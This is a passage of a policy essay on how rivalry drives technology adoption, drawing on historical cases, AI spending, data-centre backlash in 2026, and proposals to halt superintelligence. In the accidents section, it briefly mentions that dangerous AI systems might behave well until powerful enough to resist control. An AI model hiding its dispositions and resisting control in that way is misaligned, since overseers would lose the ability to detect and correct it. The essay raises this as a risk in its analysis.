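The largest test concerns the adoption of technology, not its invention. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad ask why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They think governments feel more pressure to adopt new technology when power is spread evenly among states.

In their model, a government decides how much to support a new technology, while established firms offer it money or votes to keep the technology out and consumers offer the same to let it in. The country may also get into a dispute with a foreign rival, which it is more likely to win if it has adopted the technology. Losing the dispute hurts the government, the firms and the consumers equally. The government chooses the level of support, s, that maximises

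3V(s) + F(s) + C(s)

where V is what each of the three can expect from foreign disputes, F is the technology's effect on the firms at home and C is its effect on consumers.

Suppose the firms would lose 10 and consumers would gain 6 if the government allowed the technology. Without a foreign threat, the firms outbid the consumers and the government blocks it. If the technology would also spare the firms, the consumers and the government an expected loss of 2 each in disputes abroad, the total benefit is 2 (6 − 10 + 3 × 2), so the government allows it. The threat gives the government its own reason to allow the technology and weakens the firms' resistance, because they would also suffer from a defeat. As in the race models, multiplying every number by ten doesn't change the decision. A bigger technology overcomes resistance only if its value against rivals grows faster than the losses at home.

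A foreign threat puts more pressure on a state to invest when the two countries are nearly equal in power, because a few more railways might then decide the outcome. A country facing a much stronger rival has to back down with or without them.

To measure this, Milner and Solstad use each state's share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. They average the six shares and combine the averages into an index of concentration:

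√[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where n is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if a single state has all the power.

They then followed 20 technologies, including railways, tractors, telephones, electricity and computers, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each, they calculated the yearly growth in the amount per person, such as kilometres of railway track per person. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

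The main analysis has 82,567 observations. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the annual growth in adoption rose from 4.26% to 5.6%. Over 20 years, the slower rate would multiply a country's tractors or telephones per person by about 2.3, and the faster rate by about three. The effect was larger than that of a similar change in how democratic a country was. It grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, the least useful of the 20 technologies in a conflict.

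### What 188 years can prove

The number of observations makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Every country faced the same world balance of power in any given year, so the index has only 188 values, one per year. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption across the world and compared the years directly, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation. But the index moved slowly, and its largest jumps came after major wars. Anything else that changed in the same decades could have produced part of the pattern.

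Mobile phones and the internet, for example, spread quickly in the 1990s and 2000s for reasons that had little to do with great-power rivalry, such as cheap computer chips. In Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix*, the estimated effect shrinks by almost two-fifths when communications technologies are excluded, though it remains statistically significant.

Causation could also run the other way, because countries that adopt technology become more powerful. To check this, Milner and Solstad removed steel and energy from the index, and separately left each country out of its own index, and the results held. Changes in concentration also helped predict later adoption, but not the reverse. This makes reverse causation less likely, but a third factor that affected the balance of power first and technology later would produce the same result.

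Another check in the appendix controlled for how fast adoption had grown the year before, which cut the immediate effect of concentration to about a fifth of the original estimate. Because fast adoption in one year tends to continue in the next, a lasting change in the balance of power would still have nearly the full effect over time. The link was less robust when Milner and Solstad replaced their index with the number of possible coalitions among the great powers, and it disappeared at the world level once they controlled for the spread of democracy.

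None of the 20 technologies threatened to cause a catastrophe, and most countries adopted them from abroad. Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may apply less well to the most advanced technologies, because a few dominant states can agree to keep them from other countries. The study is therefore less useful for predictions about the most capable AI, which comes mainly from two countries. Its findings are more relevant to governments deciding how quickly to let their own economies use AI.

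### Railways for Sweden

Sweden's decision on railways can show the mechanism more clearly than the averages do. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals to pay for railways. Opponents said, among other things, that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen, with royal permission, tried twice in the 1840s to raise private money but failed.

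The Crimean War broke out in October 1853. The Swedish parliament met the following month and soon decided on large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. The government put Nils Ericson, a naval engineering colonel, in charge of the main lines and had them planned with defence in mind. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

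Milner and Solstad point out that Swedes had long known that trains were useful for moving troops. Railways also cut the cost of freight by more than half, but that prospect had failed to persuade parliament for a generation. The danger abroad had changed, while the total gain from railways and the losses to landowners had not, so this is good evidence for creative insecurity.

The Swedish case is weaker support for the theory about the world balance of power. Between 1845 and 1853, the concentration index fell by only a third of a standard deviation. By Milner and Solstad's own estimate, that would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A war between Sweden's powerful neighbours is a simpler explanation. Russia's defeat in that war also changed its railway policy.

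### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and European refugees such as Leo Szilard warned the American government the next year. President Roosevelt tentatively approved building a bomb in January 1942, just after the United States entered the war, and gave final approval that December.

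Fear of a German atomic bomb was greatest in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). In June, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists were as capable as his own. The warning also supported his request for faster work.

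German scientists had in fact become pessimistic by then. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes how a miscalculation in January 1941 led them to reject graphite, which the Americans used in the first working reactor in December 1942. Germany decided in 1942 not to give a bomb priority, so for most of the project the Americans were racing a rival that had stopped trying to catch up. When Germany surrendered in 1945, its scientists had still not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

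Fear of a German atomic bomb was necessary to start the Manhattan Project, but the work continued without it because the United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent most of the money. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that the evidence was too indirect to rely on. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, American investigators in Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Only one scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, Joseph Rotblat, left because of this.

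The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its most expensive year, it accounted for about 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific organiser, had estimated in late 1942 that it would cost $400 million.

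Bush also advised Roosevelt not to defend the request before an appropriations committee, because that would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) adds that Bush doubted any committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. So legislators may be reluctant to fund an extraordinary technology because they doubt it is possible, as well as because they fear it.

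At first, the War Department paid for the Manhattan Project out of other military budgets. In 1944 it needed more, and congressional leaders hid $800 million in a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a reporter who investigated the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only about eight legislators knew. She found no questions about the item in the record of the floor debates. When one of the eight told a journalist, the Speaker of the House persuaded the journalist not to publish.

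The Manhattan Project had 120,000 workers, too many to hide. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's size and cost. He had just met Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who threatened to demand an investigation unless he was told more. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and letting a few discreet legislators visit the main sites. Engel eventually visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

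Engel did not know about the atomic bomb and objected only to possible waste. The scientists who did know about it had more serious objections. In July 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 colleagues, asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held the petition back until August, and it never reached Truman or Stimson.

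The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that the public will accept a dangerous technology if a rival is close to developing it. The war let the government keep the project secret, so the public had no chance to oppose it.

### The moon landing

Apollo was public from the start. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and put the first person in space in April 1961. Within six weeks, President Kennedy decided to send Americans to the moon. American officials worried that the Soviet Union would dominate space and that other countries would see it as the stronger power. They did not know whether the Soviets were planning a moon landing, and the Soviet government approved one only in 1964. According to slides published by the National Academies, Kennedy later looked for ways out of the commitment. In 1963, for example, he proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet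 Union.

The Apollo programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, by the figures the Congressional Research Service uses. In 1966, its most expensive year, it took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. NASA as a whole took about 4.4% of the federal budget that year, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Estimates in modern money differ widely because they include different costs and adjust for inflation differently. The Congressional Research Service gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while The Planetary Society (2019) gives $264 billion in 2019 dollars. Share of GDP is a better guide to the burden the country accepted.

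In May 1961, Gallup found 58% of Americans against the spending on a moon landing and 33% in favour, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*. The question's wording probably increased the opposition. The National Academies' *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) records that Gallup told people the landing would cost $40 billion, or about $225 each, which was twice NASA's early estimate.

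Later polls were also unfavourable. Launius (2003), in *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight*, finds that a majority throughout the 1960s thought Apollo was not worth its cost, except in a poll taken around the landing in July 1969. The New Atlantis more cautiously describes opponents as a plurality and sometimes a majority, because pollsters kept changing their questions. In a Harris poll less than a year after the landing, 56% thought the landing had not been worth the money and 39% thought it had.

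Opposition in Congress was strongest in 1963, when NASA asked for 54% more than it had the year before. By then, estimates of Apollo's total cost ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion, according to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Some Democrats wanted the money for social programmes, and some Republicans wanted a smaller budget.

Kennedy's assassination that November made Apollo part of his legacy, which helped protect it. James Webb, the head of NASA, had expected the sense of crisis to fade. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he raised the cost estimates early on so that NASA could still reach the moon if Congress gave it less than it asked for. NASA's budget peaked in fiscal year 1965, and in 1967 Congress cut the agency's request by $517 million. The cuts mostly affected plans for what would come after Apollo.

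The opponents therefore had some success, but only against spending that was not needed to beat the Soviet Union to the moon. They also had less reason to organise than workers whose trade is disappearing, because Apollo cost each taxpayer a modest amount and threatened nobody's job. Apollo shows that rivalry can overcome widespread, mild opposition, but it provides little evidence about whether rivalry would overcome opposition from people who expect to lose their livelihoods.

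### Treaties between rivals

The bomb led to a much longer race, because the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. By the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. They also agreed to considerable restraint during this rivalry. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most other countries to doing without nuclear weapons. Agreements in 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences, and a 1987 treaty abolished one class of missiles.

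These agreements reduced dangers that both superpowers faced without requiring either to accept a weaker position. Both continued testing nuclear weapons underground after 1963. Limits on the spread of these weapons protected their existing advantage, and Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the superpowers cooperated for this purpose. Satellites could count missile launchers, so each side could check much of what the other had promised.

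The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, signed in the middle of the moon race, went further by barring countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming the moon as territory. This removed some of the most valuable things a winner might have gained, yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept racing, presumably for prestige and because they had already invested so much.

The United States later left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last agreement limiting both countries' long-range weapons was due to expire in February 2026. But the treaties show that a government can compete intensely and still accept limits on the most dangerous parts of the competition. An agreement not to build AI systems that nobody can control would resemble these treaties more than a promise to stop developing AI altogether would.

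### Public money for AI

In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the national laboratories to speed up scientific research. In the order, he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But an executive order cannot provide new money, and the American government has spent far less on AI than companies have.

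The table lists some of the main commitments from 2025. They cover different periods and purposes, and actual spending may differ from what was pledged, so the figures give only rough proportions.

| | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems, mostly drones, and $8.9 billion for about a tenth of the chip-maker Intel | Roughly $400 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta in one year |
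| China | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for a national AI fund | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba promised for AI and cloud computing over three years |
| European Union | €50 billion that the European Commission planned to add to private pledges | €150 billion that companies and investors pledged over five years |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $120 billion a year today. The Pentagon requested about a ninth of that. The four companies spent more than three times the $120 billion, though some of their data centres are abroad and not all of the money was for AI. The government got its Intel shares by converting grants it had already promised, so that money was not new.

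Announcements often blur the difference between public and private investment. Trump presented the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, but the $500 billion that its backers hoped to invest over four years was not federal money. One of the first investors, however, was MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government. In the Gulf, public and private investment are hard to separate. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that the kingdom launched in May 2025, and the United Arab Emirates is building a huge data-centre campus with American partners.

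China's figures may understate the role of the state. Local governments run their own funds, state banks lend to technology companies, and officials can influence how private companies invest. In March 2025, the government announced a fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but it also covers other technologies, such as quantum computing, and relies partly on private money.

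### Rivalry, prosperity or safety

American officials rely most openly on rivalry. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump appealed to rivalry again in 2026. The plan also promised an industrial revolution. Its many recommendations included research into understanding and controlling AI systems, but it did not present that research as a reason to build them.

China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 was mainly about prosperity, with targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Security also mattered, because American limits on chip exports had made dependence on foreign technology look dangerous. In an April 2025 speech, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI. Under Taylor's theory, a country that cannot count on essential imports is likely to respond this way. Xi also spoke in April of unprecedented risks and the need to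 keep AI safe and controllable.

European leaders combined arguments about rivalry and economics. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen insisted that the AI race was far from over when she announced the European plan in February 2025, but the rivalry she described was mostly economic. The Gulf states want income that will last after oil. They also have dangerous neighbours and want closer ties with the United States, so security may matter more to them than their economic plans suggest.

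These statements are weak evidence of what moves governments. An official who wants money has good reason to mention a rival, as Compton did in 1942, and so does a company that wants permission to build. How governments spend is better evidence. If fear of China were the American government's only motive, one might expect a much larger public programme, but companies were already paying for the work because they expected to profit. In the United States, the two motives therefore support each other. Investors supply most of the money, and the foreign threat gives officials a reason to supply land, electricity and permits, even where local people object.

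## When public opposition becomes binding limits on AI

Public opposition limits what AI companies can do only if enough people vote on the issue, groups organise around it, the law gives officials the power to stop a project, and those officials are willing to use that power. German opponents of nuclear power met all four conditions. American opponents of AI have had the most success against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, and much less in limiting the systems themselves.

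### Why residents object to data centres

Most complaints are about the data centres themselves. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space. At least 142 groups in 24 states were already organising against data centres at that early stage of the backlash. Tax breaks later became another grievance. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the Democratic consultant Larry Huynh says voters saw builders receive tax breaks while their own utility bills went up.

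Some of the anger has little to do with any particular site. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a proxy for wider disputes about inequality, technology companies' low taxes and billionaires' closeness to politicians. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* presents the dispute as one about who will control AI.

Politicians' demands suggest that local concerns matter more than concerns about AI itself. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) examines 20 nominees for governor in states where developers plan heavy data center construction. Nine wanted to pause construction and 11 wanted conditions, such as making developers pay for grid upgrades or study their water use. A developer can meet those conditions without changing anything about the AI. The pauses also usually apply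 to buildings above a certain size or power demand, whatever the computers inside are for.

However, people who fear AI itself have good reason to talk about noise and water, because a planning board can reject a building for those reasons but not for threatening human survival. The stated objections may therefore understate hostility to AI. Which motive is stronger matters because companies can address local objections with concessions that would not satisfy someone who wants AI development to stop. Some developers now offer credits towards household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to give up the non-disclosure agreements that kept their plans secret.

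### Blocked projects and local pauses

Estimates of how much investment local opposition has stopped differ by a factor of two or more, partly because some include delayed projects. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) count both delayed and abandoned projects. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) and Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) count only halted or cancelled investment.

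| Reported by | Period in 2026 | What the figure covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | First quarter | Cancelled or delayed | $130 billion |
| TechSpot | Second quarter | Blocked or delayed, 45 projects | $68 billion |
| McLaren | Third quarter | Halted | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | Third quarter | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | About $130 billion |

Opponents seem to be winning more often. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 16 data center projects were cancelled in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. According to Heatmap News, developers cancelled more investment in those three months than in all of 2025, and about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Its investment total for the year is probably too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost.

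But protests do not always cause the cancellations that follow them. Like America's cancelled nuclear reactors, a data centre may be cancelled for several reasons, including a lack of electricity, customers or money. The company may also build the same capacity in another county. Heatmap News' figures are good evidence that residents can keep a data centre out of their own area, but weaker evidence that the country ends up with fewer of them.

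Many local governments have paused all large data center projects, not just individual ones. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counts over 300 local bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them from the first half of 2026. Seattle's council voted unanimously in June for a freeze after receiving more than 98,000 emails, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. Minneapolis paused very large buildings for six months, and Sarasota County in Florida stopped projects of 50 megawatts or more until at least July 2027. California cities and counties have passed or proposed at least 26 measures since June, which Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, attributes partly to slow state regulation. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes how some governments now act before any developer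 has proposed a site.

States have more power than cities but have used it less. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause, which covered environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more. Three weeks later, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most states had at least one local pause, but that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to copy Hochul.

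The most important exception was Texas, the largest market for data centres. In August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid. On 21 September he also paused environmental permits for data centres, which Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, describes as the latest in a series of escalating efforts before the election. But Texas regulators continued permitting data centres. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*.

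Abbott lost despite having $106 million in campaign funds. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists his loss among several by well-funded candidates. Regulators resumed their reviews two weeks after the election, although the grid audit was not due until December (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). The timing suggests that Abbott acted mainly because of the election, and that such a pause can end as soon as the official who ordered it no longer needs the votes. But the winner, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium that would last until the legislature passed new rules, so the pause could return in 2027.

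### How much construction has slowed

The moratoria have delayed very little of the data center capacity due in 2027. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Barkin and colleagues, reviewed the affected projects one by one and concluded in October that the moratoria would probably delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three would use about 2.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Developers planned about 21 gigawatts in the areas with moratoria, and SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2027. Most of the threatened projects already had approval or would not need it until after the moratoria ended.

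SemiAnalysis' estimate and Heatmap News' finding that half of contested projects fail measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. A council can reject a single project without passing a moratorium, and projects most often fail early, before they appear in a forecast for the following year. SemiAnalysis also left the Texas pause out of its estimate. Both organisations sell data about these projects, so neither is disinterested, although their commercial interests do not obviously push them towards opposite answers.

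Power shortages limit data centre construction more than residents do. Developers have proposed about 600 gigawatts of American data centres that still lack power, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. Some transformers take more than three years to arrive. SynMax, another firm that tracks construction, therefore expects only a little over 20 gigawatts to open in 2027. The gap between that forecast and SemiAnalysis's is about seven times the delay that SemiAnalysis attributes to moratoria. Public fear was probably not the main obstacle to American nuclear construction either.

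### AI in the 2026 midterms

Few voters named AI as a leading issue in polls earlier in the year, but candidates used data centres to connect AI with the cost of living, which voters did care about. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Sherrod Brown won in Ohio after accusing Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to companies and billionaires through a local data centre. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress.

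Newsweek also rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". This is weak evidence that they lost because of AI. Republicans on average favour data centres, and a national swing to the Democrats would have unseated many boosters even if AI had influenced nobody's vote. A fairer test would compare boosters with sceptical Republicans in similar districts.

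Local referendums are more informative because voters were deciding only on data centres. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 46 of 47 local measures in 2026 ended in favour of tighter control. Voters elsewhere might be less hostile, since places mostly hold such votes when a dispute already exists. Still, a result this lopsided gives local officials a strong reason to act. Within a week of the election, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to June 2027.

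AI companies and investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI committees at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Meta had a separate committee for state elections, with a planned budget of $65 million according to Futurism's *Influencer Era*.

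The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores, who narrowly lost. As Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out, his defeat was hardly a victory for deregulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supported a moratorium on data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks began.

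The committees' win rates are weak evidence of their influence. At one point in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed had won, according to Rep. Lieu's office. But in the general election the network spent mostly on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency committees give money to likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their record. Competitive races are a better test. The side that the crypto and AI committees supported had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been decided, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). That count combines both industries, and most of the money came from crypto.

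In Comin and Hobijn's model, a lobby fails when legislators fear losing office more than they value its payments. The midterms probably increased that fear. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in October that AI committees were already changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. However, neither of the two large networks campaigned for a halt, and the better-funded advocates of safeguards depend heavily on a company building advanced AI. A smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, comes closer to an independent opposition and has the support of union members and safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

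### Who may regulate AI

The two networks disagree most about federal *preemption*, a national law that would override state laws on AI. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook, while Public First defends the states' right to write their own. Companies say that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Preemption would also remove many of the places where opponents of AI can win. French anti-nuclear protesters had a similar disadvantage because, unlike German protesters, they could not appeal to a sympathetic state government.

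Preemption has so far failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute continued into the midterms. It did not split neatly along party lines. Public First ran advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, because he appeared to oppose preemption.

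Newsweek found that the two parties in Congress held similar views, on average, on AI regulation, safety and jobs, and differed clearly only on data centres. The Democrats' victory may therefore matter less for preemption than for data centres. A new Congress could agree on moderate national safety rules that also prevent states from passing stricter ones, which would increase regulation while reducing opponents' power to stop development.

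### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some opponents want to stop the development of a kind of AI rather than the construction of data centers. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. In October 2025, the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

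The statement had an unusually wide range of supporters. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The statement did not seek to limit other kinds of AI, so people who supported chatbots or the use of AI in medical research could also sign it.

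A wide coalition was not enough, because no existing law gave any official the power to do what it asked. Officials can block a data centre by refusing it land, water or permits. But a company does not need a permit to train a more capable model, and there is no agreed test for when a model is close to superintelligence. Signatories also had no obvious candidate to vote against.

Some of the calls for a halt that followed targeted data centres, which are easier to block. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders made the same demand. By August 2026, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, was calling for one too. A moratorium would slow both the training and the ordinary use of AI, but it would leave much of the danger in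 place if companies could reach superintelligence with the computers they already have. Lifland and colleagues instead want the whole industry to pause.

### The president's change of tone

Trump's public statements changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

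Public opposition may have contributed to the change, which came as Republican candidates were losing votes over data centres. But Trump could also have been responding to advisers, to AI companies or to new evidence of danger, and his statements alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The task force itself does not limit any company. Its leadership suggests that Trump treats superintelligence as a matter of national security, which could lead to more control over developers or more help for them.

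The president's condition about China is the clearest sign of what would be hard to change. He accepts guardrails only while the country keeps its lead, so he would drop them if China caught up, as Erdil and Besiroglu's argument predicts. For Barnett's argument to hold, guardrails would have to survive that pressure, and so far the only evidence to test it against is a change in tone.

### Rules without a mass movement

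Legislators began work on the European Union's AI Act before voters asked for it and before most Europeans had used a chatbot. The Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American companies that sell in Europe, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Regulation therefore does not always require an organised public, at least when the rules allow development to continue.

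The act's later history is less encouraging for Barnett. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and longer for AI inside regulated products. Its reasons included the need to make European companies more competitive and the lack of finished technical standards. Without a large group of voters defending the rules, officials had little to lose by delaying them.

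China's government restricts AI without facing competitive elections. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public there have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their systems. The rules forbid material that threatens the state's authority, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of rulers who fear for their own position. The rules limit what chatbots may tell people much more than how capable the systems may become. Chinese residents have fewer ways than Americans to stop a data centre they dislike, and the government promotes AI adoption through its "AI Plus" policy.

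### Accidents as a trigger

A lasting ban on advanced AI would need far more support than any of these rules. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think accidents could create that support. Sterri and Skjelbred summarize their argument in *Automation and Its Discontents* before proposing an alternative. The three philosophers argue that people are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm. Safety work that prevents small accidents may therefore keep the public complacent until a much larger disaster. They suggest it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for banning research into dangerous systems.

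Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that it would work, because companies can describe a small accident as a fault they have fixed, and a very large one may leave nobody able to respond. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they are powerful enough to resist control, giving no useful warning.

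The history of nuclear power partly supports Cappelen and colleagues. Chernobyl and Fukushima helped to end nuclear power in Italy and Germany, which already had strong anti-nuclear movements, but France kept using its reactors after both accidents. A mixed response like this would not be enough for AI, because a single country that carried on could still build the system every other country had banned. Tan's model gives another reason for doubt, because in it a limited disaster does not reduce the prize for winning the race.

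### Job losses as a trigger

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment could instead lead to limits on AI. Rapid automation would hurt workers in many countries at once, and companies could not dismiss it as a technical fault. Unions have members, money and experience of working across borders, which most AI safety groups lack. Small businesses and employers' organisations might join them if AI threatened their survival. Governments could then freeze AI capabilities at a level that leaves people employable, which would also protect people from more dangerous systems.

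The strategy depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, governments can calm workers with small concessions, new jobs can replace some of the old ones, and people who lose their work may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that people who want a ban might therefore have to support faster automation at first and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They consider this less objectionable than allowing accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines.

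Sterri and Skjelbred also list ways their strategy could go wrong. Skilled people who lose their jobs might misuse AI, angry voters might choose an authoritarian government that refuses to cooperate with others, and instability might make war more likely. The strategy would also require some safety advocates to speed up automation while others organised the people it harmed. They admit that the strategy could defeat itself if the public found out about it, which is a serious problem because they have published it.

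Zhang's experiments also offer little support for this strategy, because warnings about automation did not change workers' policy views. But the Swing riots suggest that voters who had lost much of their income might react more strongly than people who had only read a warning.

A bigger difficulty is that AI could become dangerous inside a few laboratories before it replaces workers elsewhere. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying unless companies earn money from widely used products, so widespread automation should come before the danger. But Heatmap News puts expected investment by the largest technology companies in 2026 at more than $800 billion, which suggests that investors will pay a great deal before those earnings arrive. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI researchers may be among the first workers whom AI replaces, and their employers would be very unlikely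 to call for a ban.

Americans have already passed restrictions because of concerns about electricity bills and land use, without a catastrophe or mass unemployment. Such grievances can start a movement, but it might disband if it won cheaper electricity.

### Could a backlash go too far?

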